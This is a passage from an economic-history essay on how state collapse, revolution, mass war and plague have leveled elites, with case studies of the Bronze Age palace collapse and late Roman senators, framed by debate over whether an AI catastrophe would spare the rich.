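# Historical leveling of elites by state collapse, revolution, mass war and plague, and what it suggests about AI catastrophes

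## The claim that only violent shocks reduce inequality, and how leveling is measured

Leveling is a fall in the inequality of income or wealth within a society. It can happen even when everyone becomes poorer, if the rich lose the largest share of what they had.

Since the 2010s, economic historians have had much better records of past inequality, some reaching back to the fourteenth century. In most of the places and periods these records cover, inequality rose or stayed high. The exceptions tend to occur around the time of disasters. Wars, revolutions, epidemics and failing governments have sometimes ruined the elite, the small group with the most wealth or political power in a society. Similar disasters have also left elites unharmed or made them richer, and historians disagree about why.

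The same history bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers warn that AI could cause or enable a disaster that kills or ruins very many people, and some critics regard this as a worry of the privileged. Kate Crawford's 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* argued that fear of superintelligent machines distracts from the discrimination that AI systems already build into workplaces and courts. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* (2025) reports a similar view from the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, that the promised AI future is really a collective anxiety of very wealthy and powerful people.

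*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the charge that worrying about extinction distracts from present harms, partly by pointing out that many people worry about both. This leaves open who would be hurt. The usual reply is that a catastrophe would spare nobody, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put most strongly in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed in Arc. Extinction would leave nobody with a fortune, so this reply needs no historical evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes such existential risks from catastrophic ones, which would affect millions or billions of people but still allow societies to recover. It is much less obvious that the rich would fall with everyone else in a disaster of that kind, and past disasters are the nearest thing to evidence.

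### Scheidel's four shocks

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel argues that four kinds of violent shock account for every major fall in inequality on record: mass-mobilization war, transformative revolution, state collapse and catastrophic plague. He calls them the Four Horsemen. Eaton (2017), in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?*, quotes the book's verdict on economic equality: "with the rarest of exceptions, it was only ever brought forth in sorrow".

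Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have required a violent shock, but he does not claim that a violent shock will always cause one. He spends considerable effort ruling out shocks that did not. His conditions for when a shock reduces inequality are therefore the most useful part of his work for judging whether a future disaster would bring down the rich.

Of the four kinds of shock, war has the strictest conditions for reducing inequality. A mass-mobilization war draws a large part of a country's people and economy into the fighting, and most wars did not do this. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), an extract from his book's introduction, Scheidel writes that wars of conquest and plunder tended to enrich the winning elite and impoverish the losing one, while wars with a less clear outcome had no predictable effect.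 Even the Napoleonic wars and the American Civil War gave mixed results. The clearest cases are the two world wars. Ancient city-states such as Athens and Sparta, where mass military service went along with egalitarian institutions, are less certain examples. In the world wars, physical destruction, inflation, very high taxes and government control of the economy all reduced large fortunes. Governments also needed the whole population to cooperate and, as Scheidel puts it in Quartz's *How to reduce inequality*, had to offer people something in return, which helps to explain why voting rights and trade unions spread around those years.

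A transformative revolution takes property from one class and changes who may own it. Most were the communist revolutions of the twentieth century, which expropriated owners and then often collectivized the property. Peasant revolts and urban risings were common before modern times but usually failed, and civil wars in developing countries tend to make incomes less equal. Scheidel sees leveling by revolution as roughly proportional to bloodshed. The French Revolution killed far fewer people than the communist revolutions and reduced inequality less.

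State collapse is the breakdown of a government's power to tax, protect property and keep order. Scheidel considers it a particularly reliable leveler in the premodern world, with examples going back some 4,000 years to the end of Old Kingdom Egypt and of the Akkadian empire in Mesopotamia. He told Stanford in January 2017 that everybody is worse off when a state falls apart, "but the rich have more to lose". The premodern rich either held high office or had ties to people who did, and they relied on the state for whatever protection it gave to business beyond subsistence farming. They lost those offices, ties and protection when the state collapsed.

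Plague works differently, because it kills people and leaves land and buildings intact. When a third of the population of a farming society died, labor became scarce relative to land. Real wages (pay measured by what it can buy) rose and rents fell, so workers gained at the expense of landlords and employers. Plague has this effect only if the death toll is enormous, the economy runs on land and manual labor, and the elite fails to hold wages down by force, as many elites tried to do. Later epidemics could kill on a similar scale without leveling. In Nolan's *A Scholar of Pandemics and Inequality Peers Into America's Future*, an interview from the Covid-19 pandemic, Scheidel says that by the seventeenth century the rich had found legal means to keep their fortunes whole. Covid-19 killed far too few people to make labor scarce, as Scheidel (2020) expected in *Inequality and Instability in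 the Time of COVID-19*. He thought it would widen inequality in the short term, because lockdowns burdened people so unevenly and so many low-paid workers had lost their jobs.

Scheidel also examines peaceful causes of leveling and finds them weak. Land reform has reduced inequality most where it was backed by violence or the threat of it. Economic crises have only short-lived effects. He finds no good evidence that democracy or economic growth reduces inequality by itself. The most promising peaceful case is Latin America in the early 2000s, where incomes became more equal, though he calls the change modest and doubts that it will last. Duncan Green of the charity Oxfam, who discussed the book with Scheidel in *The Great Leveller* (2017), thought Scheidel dismissed peaceful leveling too quickly, given how many developing countries had reduced inequality in recent decades.

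The thesis is hard to test against examples from after 1945 because Scheidel counts indirect effects as well as direct ones. He argues that the world wars and the fear of communism changed policy and expectations even in countries that neither fought nor had a revolution. This is plausible, but it means that one can nearly always trace a peaceful fall in inequality back to some earlier violence. Scientific American's *Is Nuclear War the Only Cure for Inequality?* quotes a related complaint from the economist Gregory Clark, that Scheidel's shocks are "descriptive regularities, not mechanisms".

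The last part of the thesis is that leveling wears off. New states replaced failed ones and brought new elites. Populations recovered after plagues, and wages fell again. In the interview with Nolan, Scheidel says workers' gains after the Black Death of 1347–52 lasted 100 to 150 years. The leveling effects of the world wars faded over some decades as top tax rates and union membership fell. Scheidel thought in 2017 that all four shocks were dormant and unlikely to return in the foreseeable future, and that nothing of similar strength had replaced them.

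### Seven centuries of rising inequality

Scheidel's thesis reaches back to the Stone Age, so some of its evidence is very thin. For the distant past he uses evidence such as skeleton heights, records of wages and rations, and differences in house size. Better evidence exists from about 1300 onward, at least for a few Western countries, and *Inequality in history* (Alfani, 2024) surveys it. Guido Alfani, an economic historian at Bocconi University in Milan, led much of the reconstruction of medieval and early modern wealth distributions from local sources.

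Alfani finds that inequality of both income and wealth has tended to grow for seven hundred years, except in the century or so after the Black Death and from the start of the First World War to the mid-1970s. Outside these two periods, inequality rose almost without a break in nearly every area with good data. The main exception is Germany in the seventeenth century, during and after the Thirty Years' War.

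This pattern fits poorly with the economist Simon Kuznets's 1955 suggestion that inequality rises while a country industrializes and then falls as its economy matures, even without a catastrophe. Kuznets warned that the idea was about 95 percent speculation, and Alfani regards it as obsolete. Inequality was rising centuries before the Industrial Revolution, it rose in Italian states whose economies were stagnating, and it rose again in most Western countries after the 1970s, when under Kuznets's theory it should have settled at a low level.

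Alfani partly attributes the rise in inequality without economic growth to taxation. Early modern European states needed more and more money for war and raised it through regressive taxes, which take a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. In the Republic of Venice around 1550, the poorest tenth of the population paid 5.4% to 6% of its income to the central state, and the richest twentieth paid 3.9% to 4.4%. By 1750, the rates were roughly 9% to 10% for the poorest tenth and 7% to 7.5% for the richest twentieth. Each increase widened the income gap between the two groups a little, and the rich could save the difference and buy property with it.

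The record has large gaps. Only Italy and Germany have wealth series going back to the fourteenth century. England's starts in 1520 and the American one around 1770. Many of the early figures are fifty years apart. Evidence that inequality was already rising before the Black Death comes mostly from parts of Italy, and a study of English counties found no clear trend in those years. No country outside the West has a series of comparable length. With only two interruptions to rising inequality in seven centuries, there is also little to generalize from, and Alfani is more cautious about doing so than Scheidel. He agrees that only truly major catastrophes broke the trend, but holds that whether a given catastrophe does so depends on the laws and institutions in place. Recent crises have not broken it. In the United States the richest tenth received 42.8% of all income in 2000 and 45.6% in 2021,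 after a financial crisis and the first years of a pandemic.

### Top shares and the Gini coefficient

That last figure is a top share, the part of all income or wealth that goes to the richest 1% or 10%. It is the simplest measure of inequality. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* puts the richest 10%'s share of global income in 2025 at 53% and the bottom half's at 8%.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole distribution. It runs from 0, where all households have the same amount, to 1, where a single household has everything. It is calculated from a curve showing the share of the total held by the poorest 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of households. Under perfect equality the curve is a straight diagonal, but in any real society it falls below that line. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient?* gives the formula A / (A + B), where A is the area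 between the diagonal and the curve, and B is the area under the curve.

Suppose a society has ten households, nine with 1 unit of wealth each and one with 11. Total wealth is 20, and the top tenth holds 55% of it. The curve rises in a straight line to the point where 90% of households hold 45% of the wealth, then climbs steeply to 100%. The area under the curve is 0.275 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the area between them, A, is 0.225 and the Gini is 0.225 / 0.5 = 0.45. When everyone outside the top group has the same amount, as here, the Gini also equals the group's share of wealth minus its share of households, or 0.55 − 0.10. Two different shocks then hit the society.

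| | Each of the nine | The rich household | Total | Top tenth's share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 11 | 20 | 55% | 0.45 |
| The rich household loses most | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 40% | 0.30 |
| Everyone loses half | 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 0.45 |

A fall of 0.15 in the Gini is very large by historical standards. After the Black Death, Italy's wealth Gini fell from just over 0.7 to about 0.62 or 0.63.

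The two measures can diverge. Suppose the rich household keeps its 11, but wealth among the other nine becomes unequal, so that three own 0.5, three own 1 and three own 1.5. The top share is still 55%, but the Gini rises to 0.54. Alfani reports that in the historical data, however, the share of the richest tenth and the Gini have moved closely together. Historians can therefore often use a top share when the sources describe only the rich. For groups smaller than the top 1%, the share can become erratic because it may depend on the fortunes of a few individuals.

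It matters whether one measures income or wealth. Income is what a household receives over a year, and wealth is what it owns. Wealth is nearly always more unequal. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the top tenth of the world's adults own three-quarters of all wealth, and the top 1% alone own 37%. A shock can also reduce one before the other. A landlord whose tenants have died may own the same fields but collect half the rent, so his income falls first and his wealth falls only as the price of land comes down. Most evidence from before 1800 concerns wealth, because states taxed property and rarely taxed income. Alfani thinks it reasonable to assume that in farming societies the two moved in the same direction over the long run.

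### Relative and absolute losses

In the table's middle row, the society has become much more equal, but every household is worse off. Scheidel told Quartz that state collapse is an even less desirable way of leveling than the others, because it leaves everyone objectively poorer and merely wipes out the differences. RANE's *The Price We Pay for Better Living* (2017), a review of Scheidel's book, argues that stagnant living standards are a bigger problem in the early twenty-first century than rising inequality.

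Inequality falls only if the rich lose a larger proportion of what they had, so "the rich have more to lose" cannot be the whole explanation of leveling. In the bottom row of the table, everyone loses half. The rich household loses 5.5 and each of the others loses 0.5, but the Gini and the top share stay the same. Scheidel's account of state collapse gives a reason to expect the rich to lose proportionally more, since income from office and political favor can disappear completely while a peasant goes on farming. There is also a limit to how much the poor can lose and stay alive. If the figures in the table were incomes, and a household needed 0.5 to survive, the rich household in the middle row would be taking everything above bare subsistence, and the Gini would still be only 0.30. A low Gini in a ruined society may therefore mean only that there is little left to take.

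Both measures also cover only the living, which makes them an odd way to assess disasters that kill many people. Suppose five of the nine poor households in the original ten-household example die. If the four surviving poor households inherit the dead households' wealth, the Gini falls from 0.45 to 0.35. If the rich household inherits it all, the Gini rises to 0.60. The death toll is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rules of inheritance.

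### Three ways for an elite to fall

Leveling makes the distribution of income or wealth more equal, but a historian who asks what became of an elite may be asking about something else. The same families can stay at the top with a smaller share. Members of the elite can be killed or driven out. Another group can also replace them, as when a conqueror gives the estates of the defeated to his own followers.

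Only a loss of share is certain to show up in inequality figures. If the rich household in the example dies out and a cousin inherits the 11, the Gini stays at 0.45. It also stays at 0.45 if one of the nine poor households seizes the 11 and leaves the old owner with 1, even though the old owner is now poor. Scheidel does not count wars of conquest as levelers because they often ruin one elite and enrich another. A communist revolution could bring loss of share, death and displacement all at once, and the descendants of the old elite might still work their way back up. Measures of inequality cannot detect this return, which is called persistence, so researchers have to trace surnames and family lines across generations.

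People who say that an AI catastrophe would not spare the privileged could mean any of these outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a disaster might kill rich and poor at the same rate and still leave the surviving rich with a larger share of wealth than before.

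## The palace societies that fell around 1200 BC

In the Late Bronze Age collapse, around 1200 BC, several kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades of one another, after centuries of trade and correspondence between them. The palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned, the Hittite state in what is now Turkey broke up, and the port of Ugarit on the Syrian coast was destroyed and never recovered. This is one of the clearest ancient examples of state collapse. The elite in these three places (the kings, their officials and the merchants who served them) seem to have lost almost everything. The evidence is poor, partly because the scribes who might have described the collapse worked for the palaces.

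### How a palace made its living

Arena (2015) describes the Mycenaean palace as a center for economic, administrative, military, political and religious business. Its ruler was called the wanax. According to Nakassis, Galaty and Parkinson (2010), most palaces had a large hall with a central hearth and a throne to the right of the entrance, with storerooms and offices nearby. Clerks kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek.

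The tablets from Knossos on Crete give the best view of how goods moved. Murray (2017), in *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece*, summarizes the wool business there. The palace claimed the wool of about 100,000 sheep, some 30 to 50 tons a year, and passed it to groups of women who made it into cloth. The tablets list 500 of these women, though there may have been twice as many, and the palace owed them food rations. The cloth returned to the palace for finishing and was then sent out again, probably for exchange. The Mycenaean states used goods such as cloth and perfumed oil to obtain bronze, gold, ivory and glass from abroad.

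Murray adds that the luxuries did not work like money, because rulers used them to seal alliances with other members of the elite and could not easily turn them into anything else. Most of a wanax's wealth therefore lay in his position between the people who supplied goods and the people who received them. Without wool and grain coming in, he had no rations to hand out, so he lost his workers, then the cloth they made, and then the gifts that kept his allies loyal. Tablets from Pylos do list an estate belonging to the wanax, but he presumably needed the same officials and dependents to farm and guard it.

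The Hittite kings also depended on deliveries. Their officials collected grain in state storehouses, including huge underground silos at the capital, Hattusa. Ugarit was a trading intermediary, and merchants working for its palace handled copper and tin, the two ingredients of bronze. In the city's last years, its king wrote to the pharaoh asking for grain. The Greek palaces were tiny compared with these eastern states. *Collections* (2026) remarks that the whole urban core of a major Greek settlement would fit inside a single Near Eastern monument.

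Nobody has settled why so many states failed together. The archaeologist Eric Cline, in the book *1177 B.C.*, blames a combination of drought, famine, earthquakes and invaders. *Navigating the precipice* proposes that trouble spread from one society to the next through the trade network. Murray doubts that a breakdown in trade brought down the Greek palaces. She counts 209 imported objects in Greece from the last palace period, 111 from the period after it and 77 from the one after that, while the population fell by about half. Imports per person therefore changed much less than the total. These are very small numbers, and if they are adjusted for the length of each period under one of the two rival chronologies, imports fall to a third. They still suggest that ships kept coming but there were fewer customers, which would mean the wanax lost his palace before he lost his foreign luxuries.

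### What disappeared in Greece

*Collections* dates the first signs of trouble to around 1250 BC, when Thebes suffered destruction and other centers strengthened their walls. Between about 1200 and 1180 BC, nearly every palace center in Greece burned or collapsed. The Linear B script disappeared with them, and Greeks did not write again until they adopted an alphabet some four centuries later. They also stopped building beehive-shaped stone tombs on the scale of those made for Mycenaean rulers.

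The office of wanax vanished too. The word survived mainly in poetry and prayer, as a title for gods and for heroes such as Agamemnon. The humbler title of basileus rose in status. In the tablets a basileus is a local headman, sometimes in charge of a group of bronze smiths. In Homer's poems he is a lord, and in later Greek the word means king. The most likely explanation is that a basileus had authority in his own community before the palaces fell and did not need a palace to keep it.

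Knodell, in *Societies in Transition in Early Greece* (2021), finds it plausible that such local leaders helped to bring the palaces down, which would also explain why nobody revived the system. At Tiryns, people built a new hall over the ruins of the old one, but it covered about half the area. Elsewhere, leaders competed by giving feasts, which the palaces had once organized and recorded. Some households owned much larger cooking pots than others and stored more food than they needed to survive. Rank still existed, but Knodell thinks it was local and could change quickly.

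Some regions of Greece had never had a palace. Arena argues that Achaia, in the northwestern Peloponnese, was independent of the major palaces throughout. In central Greece, Knodell finds the most dramatic changes in the areas that palaces had ruled. At Elateia and Medeon, which lay outside those areas, elite families lived through the same upheavals as the palace rulers but went on using the same chamber tombs, which suggests that they kept their standing for generations. This is some of the best evidence that dependence on the palace, more than general hardship, decided who fell. It is not conclusive, because a family can keep using an ancestral tomb after losing most of its wealth.

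No one knows what happened to the palace rulers. The Pylos tablets seem to name the last king, Ekhelawon in one common reading, but no known record mentions him after the palace burned. He may have died in the fire, fled abroad or become a farmer. The collapse certainly destroyed his office and his income, but no source shows whether his family survived.

### Inequality from houses and graves

Without tax records or wills, archaeologists have to infer inequality from what people built and buried. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* (Crema, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) describes the recent spread of Gini coefficients calculated from house sizes and burials. For houses, archaeologists measure the floor area of each excavated home in a settlement and treat it as an amount of wealth. The largest such effort is the Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project, which published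 a group of papers in April 2025. It covers about 47,000 houses from more than 1,700 settlements, according to the University of Oxford's *New analysis of archaeological data reveals how agriculture and governance have shaped wealth inequality*.

House size is an imperfect measure of wealth, because a bigger house may hold more people and a community may frown on showing off. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, compared the ancient patterns with those in the modern United States to find out what differences in house size mean economically. Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, expect house size to understate inequality in wealth and warn that building materials, preservation and storage habits can distort the measure.

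Two problems are especially serious for Greece after 1200 BC. Some archaeologists think that most houses of the period were flimsy and have left no trace. If so, the surviving sample may leave out the poor. The second problem is that the project's Gini coefficients compare houses only within a single settlement. If a palace town burned and the villages around it survived, each village's Gini would stay the same, even though the region's richest household was gone.

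Graves are also an imperfect guide to wealth, because mourners decide what to bury and a poor grave may reflect a change of custom. Murray notes that in some periods only part of society received the kind of burial that archaeologists can find. Comparing goods per grave would be misleading, because most Bronze Age tombs held several people and most Iron Age graves held one. Bronze objects become rarer in the early Iron Age, but Murray suggests that bronze may also have gone out of fashion as a mark of class.

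There appear to be no Gini coefficients, from houses or graves, for comparing Greece before and after the collapse. De Raaff (2023) calculated coefficients for about 100 houses on the Greek mainland, but the houses date from 2200 to 1600 BC, before the palaces. Their sizes varied little, and de Raaff asks whether that reflects general poverty, social rules against display or something else. The University of Oxford reports high inequality among households at Bronze Age Knossos but gives no figure and no later comparison. RANE concedes in its review of Scheidel that one can only rarely calculate a Gini coefficient for ancient collapses.

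The GINI project offers an indirect reason to expect that inequality fell. Bogaard and colleagues distinguish farming systems limited by labor, where land is plentiful, from those limited by land or other property that parents can pass on. Land-limited systems often relied on plough oxen, which let one household farm a large area. At Knossos, the palace lent oxen to sharecroppers. Across the world, the average house-size Gini was 0.239 at 734 labor-limited sites and 0.394 at 442 land-limited ones. In Europe the averages were 0.237 and 0.349. If the population of Greece halved and the palaces' ox teams disappeared, farming should have become more labor-limited and inequality should have dropped. This prediction is based on averages, and the two groups overlap considerably.

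Poverty also suggests that inequality fell, since an elite cannot take what its people need to survive. RANE's review puts the highest possible income Gini at about 0.45 for a farming society with average incomes of $1.50 to $2.00 a day (in 1990 dollars), and at about 0.2 where incomes average $1.00. The case for leveling in Greece is therefore strong, but it rests on the loss of palaces, tombs and offices, so nobody can say how much inequality fell.

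### The elites that survived

Cline's second book on the period, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), follows eight societies through the centuries after the collapse. In *Resilience and Rebirth* (2024), an article based on the book's conclusions, he ranks the Hittites and the Mycenaeans last, as their societies collapsed almost completely. In Big Think's *The collapse that accidentally built the modern world*, he ranks the Phoenicians and the Cypriots first and the Assyrians and Babylonians second. According to Audioboom's summary of another interview, the Egyptians merely coped.

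These grades apply to whole societies, and the fate of a society's elite does not automatically follow from its grade. The Publishers Weekly review of *After 1177 B.C.* describes, for example, how a weaker Nile slowed Egypt's economy and eventually deprived the country of its military power, which led to coups and intrigue. A pharaoh could easily lose his throne, but Egypt kept the throne itself and the scribes and officials who made it worth having. Assyria and Babylonia also kept their kings, governments and writing. Cline attributes this partly to the great rivers on which all three countries lay.

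The Phoenician cities of Byblos, Sidon and Tyre, on the coast of modern Lebanon, prospered after the collapse and took over much of the trade that Ugarit had handled. From the tenth century BC, as Knodell describes, Tyrian merchants expanded westward in search of metals and eventually traded as far as Spain. When Assyria grew strong again and demanded tribute, the Phoenician cities could afford to pay. Their merchants depended on long-distance trade at least as much as any wanax, so that dependence cannot by itself explain why the Greek kings fell. The Phoenician cities seem to have escaped destruction, and they still had harbors, ships and contacts after Ugarit, their main competitor, was gone.

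Even the Hittite royal family partly survived. One branch already governed Carchemish, on the Euphrates, and continued to rule there after Hattusa was empty. It could outlast the empire because it had its own city and government. House sizes from the Near East also do not suggest a general leveling. Villages became more equal, but inequality within towns was higher in the Iron Age than in the Bronze Age.

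### Commoners, and the rich graves at Lefkandi

Murray estimates that Greece had about 600,000 people under the palaces and 330,000 around 1000 BC. Murray reaches the first figure by assuming 15 palace centers of 60 hectares each, with 200 people per hectare and two and a half country dwellers for every town dweller, and the second by working backward from about two million Greeks in the fourth century BC at a growth rate of 0.3 percent a year. Both estimates are rough, but the number of known settlements also fell, from 296 to 134 and then to 90. Earlier scholars proposed losses of 75 or even 90 percent. A minority, including the archaeologist John Papadopoulos, thinks people mostly dispersed into places that are hard to find.

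Murray considers both a sudden loss of about three-quarters of the population, followed by growth, and a slow decline by half over two centuries. The slow decline requires a loss of only about a third of a percent a year, which emigration and slightly more deaths than births could produce. The sudden loss would mean that most families died or fled. The evidence is not yet good enough to tell which happened.

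Material life became simpler. Murray finds no sign that anyone in Greece went on making luxury goods, which ordinary people had hardly owned. Small-scale craft production appears at 35 percent of sites after the collapse, compared with 15 percent before, as communities that had relied on specialists made their own pots and cloth. The women in the Knossos workshops might have gained their freedom when such a system ended, or lost their only source of food. Sharecroppers no longer owed the palace anything, but they also lost the chance to borrow its oxen. Luke Kemp argues in Aeon's *The great myth of empire collapse* that collapse often helped ordinary people, while Cline objects that describing this period only as a transition risks "whitewashing or minimizing the human element". There is too little evidence to show whether Greek commoners gained more than they lost.

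Conspicuous wealth returned long before the population had recovered. At Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, excavators in the early 1980s uncovered a building about 50 meters long, usually dated to around 950 BC. Beneath its floor lay the ashes of a man in a bronze vessel from Cyprus, the skeleton of a woman wearing gold ornaments, and four horses. The community then buried the whole building under a mound. This took an impressive amount of labor at a time when Greeks lived mostly in villages, some with fewer than a hundred people.

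More rich graves followed in the cemetery beside the mound. One held a man archaeologists call the warrior-trader, and Knodell thinks he may have been a Phoenician. Judging by the burials, the most extreme leveling at the top of Greek society lasted roughly 250 years, though one site is not enough to date the change for all of Greece. Nothing links the couple at Lefkandi to the families who had ruled from the palaces. The palaces never came back, and the states that emerged in the eighth century were city-states with a different kind of ruling class.

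## The end of the Western Roman Empire and its richest families

The Western Roman Empire left laws, letters, histories and the names of many leading families, whereas the Mycenaean palaces, which fell more than 1,600 years earlier, left almost no record of how rich their rulers were or what became of them. From AD 395, one emperor ruled the eastern provinces from Constantinople and another ruled the West, usually from northern Italy. The western government lost Britain, Gaul, Spain and North Africa during the fifth century, and in 476 the general Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy.

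This section is mainly about the senators of Rome, the largest private landowners in the West. They survived as an elite through two sacks of the city and the end of the western emperors, until a long war in the mid-sixth century destroyed them. Smaller landowners in the provinces fared better or worse depending on where they lived.

### Senatorial fortunes and Roman inequality

Most of the surviving figures on senators' finances come from one passage by Olympiodorus, a Greek historian of the early fifth century. *Probus' Praetorian Games* (Cameron 1984) translates and discusses the passage. Olympiodorus wrote that many Roman households received 4,000 Roman pounds of gold (about 1.3 metric tons) a year from their estates, plus grain, wine and other produce worth a third as much. Households of the second rank received 1,000 or 1,500 pounds of gold.

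Senators spent much of this on display. When a senator's son became praetor, an office whose holder put on public games, his father usually paid for them. Symmachus, a senator of only middling wealth by Olympiodorus's standards, spent 2,000 pounds of gold on his son's games, and a richer man called Maximus spent 4,000. These round numbers come from a single writer and give only a rough scale. *Responses to the Sack of Rome in 410* (Salzman 2021) describes how the Gothic general Alaric threatened Italy in 408 to make the Romans pay him for his past service. After a long debate, the Senate paid him 4,000 pounds of gold, about one top household's income for a year.

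No comparable estimate of inequality across the whole population exists for around 400. The best estimates describe the second century, when the empire was at its largest. Scheidel and Friesen (2009), in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, call their method "controlled conjecture". They first estimated the empire's total income at almost 20 billion sesterces a year, equivalent to about 50 million tons of wheat, for some 70 million people. They then estimated the likely number of senators, knights, town councillors and other rich households, assuming that the number of households fell by two-thirds each time wealth doubled. They chose two-thirds because one-half would have produced too many enormous fortunes and three-quarters too few. They divided the remaining income among everyone else. On these assumptions, the richest 1.5% of households received 15% to 25% of all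 income, and the Gini coefficient was 0.42 to 0.44.

Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025), in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, refined this by building a separate income table for each region, assuming that more urban regions were richer. They estimated a Gini of 0.46 around AD 165, with 19% of income going to the top 1% and 25% to the poorest half. Inequality in Rome was then about 69% of the highest level possible without pushing people below physical subsistence. In Han China, the same measure was 80%.

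Scholars disagree about what happened between then and 400. Most historians think that wealth in the West became more concentrated, as small landowners declined and a few families amassed huge estates. *Income Level and Income Inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean Region, c. 14–700* (Milanovic 2019) argues that inequality probably fell, because the empire was becoming poorer and there was less to take. Both could be true in a sense if a small elite took a growing part of a shrinking surplus. That would have looked like extreme inequality to people at the time but produced a lower Gini.

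### How the fortunes depended on the empire

These families spread their property widely. Melania the Younger was an heiress who gave up her wealth for a religious life in the early fifth century. *La crisis del Bajo Imperio en Occidente en la obra de Salviano*, drawing on ancient accounts of her life, lists estates she owned in Spain, southern Italy, Sicily, North Africa and Britain. An owner like her could visit few of her estates and relied on the empire at nearly every step between the harvest and her income.

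Tenants worked the land and paid rent to an agent. If they refused or ran away, the agent needed officials to enforce the lease and the laws that tied many tenants to the soil. If a neighbor seized a field, the agent needed a court that recognized the owner's title and a governor to enforce its verdict. The produce then had to reach a market. The historian Chris Wickham argues in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005) that state shipping made this much cheaper, because vessels carrying tax grain from Africa to Rome could also carry private cargo. Finally, someone had to buy the produce with gold coins, which the state put into circulation mainly by paying its soldiers and officials.

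Senators could not easily replace this protection with their own. *The Romans Demilitarised* describes how citizens had long since ceased to have a duty to fight, and how by the early fifth century professional soldiers, many recruited outside the empire, did all the fighting. Senators held high civilian offices, which gave them influence over appointments, lawsuits and taxes, but they did not usually command troops.

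They also used that influence in ways that weakened the army. Landowners normally had to supply recruits from among their tenants, but in 398, according to Salzman, an embassy from the Senate persuaded the emperor Honorius to excuse senators. *Několik poznámek k pozdní antice z hlediska bohatství a chudoby* (Bednaříková, 1997) finds more generally that the state in the West grew poorer while the large landowners kept great wealth.

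Holding land in six provinces protected a family well against a local drought or raid, but not against the breakup of the empire, because each new frontier could cut the family off from part of its estate. Someone whose land was all in one valley had far less to begin with, but needed only one ruler to respect the title.

### From the sack of Rome to the Gothic War

Alaric's army finally entered Rome in August 410 and plundered it for three days. Soldiers searched rich houses for anything they could carry and seized nobles for ransom. The sack shocked people across the Mediterranean, but it did not destroy the senators' income, which came from land. Between 423 and 425, a young man named Probus spent 1,200 pounds of gold on his games, although Cameron argues that his family was comfortable but nowhere near the front rank.

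The loss of North Africa was much more serious. The Vandals crossed from Spain in 429 and took Carthage ten years later. Their king, Geiseric, confiscated estates in the rich province around the city and gave them to his followers. Some of the owners fled to Italy or the East, and senators in Rome lost their African rents. Milanovic estimates that North Africa around 400 had the highest average income of any region in the empire, at 1.4 times subsistence.

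The government lost the region's taxes as well. It recovered part of North Africa by treaty, but the damage there was so bad that in 445 the emperor Valentinian III cut the taxes of two provinces to an eighth of their former level. He had already admitted in a law of 444 that his revenue could not feed and clothe the army. With fewer soldiers, the government lost more provinces and the taxes that supported its army. Landowners whom the emperor could no longer protect made terms with whoever could. *The “Falls” of Rome* (2022), a review of Salzman's book, points to recent work on such alliances between local Roman nobles and barbarian armies in Africa, Gaul and Spain, which further weakened the central government.

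In Italy, the senators adapted well. The Vandals sacked Rome again in 455, and Odoacer ended the line of western emperors in 476, but Salzman finds that senators returned to the city, held office and repaired public buildings after each crisis. Odoacer and his successor Theoderic, king of the Ostrogoths, needed their cooperation. Theoderic brought 100,000 to 200,000 people to Italy and rewarded his warriors with "thirds". Carabia (2024), in *(re)Claiming the West*, notes that historians still disagree whether this meant a third of the land or a third of the taxes, which the newcomers then used to buy land. If it was land, many owners lost a third of an estate, whereas if it was taxes, the king bore most of the cost and the old fortunes in Italy survived nearly whole. Carabia describes the Roman aristocracy of the 530s as still wealthy and active, which fits better with taxes, although the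 settlement was concentrated in northern and central Italy and many senators owned land farther south.

In 535, the eastern emperor Justinian sent an army to recover Italy. The war lasted almost twenty years, and armies besieged Rome five times. The historian Procopius, who had served with the eastern forces, wrote that the Gothic king Totila collected the rents of the great estates in place of their owners. Totila also refused to return slaves who had deserted to him. When his army took Rome in 546, members of senatorial families went from house to house begging for bread. One of them was Rusticiana, the daughter of one leading senator and the widow of another, the philosopher Boethius. She had spent much of her fortune feeding the hungry. In 552, the Goths killed 300 hostages, the children of prominent Italian families.

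After Justinian won the war, he issued the Pragmatic Sanction of 554 to undo the damage. Vasilief, in *A History of the Byzantine Empire*, says it restored the large landowners' rights. Salzman thinks it did them lasting harm because, in H-Soz-Kult's summary, the reforms "removed the structural supports" of the senators' power. They changed how the state collected taxes and ran local government, so competing for office in Rome no longer brought much reward. Many families who had left during the war stayed away. In 568 the Lombards invaded and took much of Italy, and the rights Justinian had restored were worth very little in the areas they held.

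The population of Rome fell from as many as a million in 300 to perhaps 25,000 in 600. The most famous senatorial families disappear from the record in the seventh century, and the Senate House became a church. The families may not have died out, since some members had moved to Constantinople and others, including Pope Gregory the Great, had entered the clergy. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, on a book by the historian Peter Brown, describes much of the great senators' wealth as either lost or passed to the church. When a bishop took over an estate intact, the only change for its tenants was who owned the land.

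### Britain and Gaul

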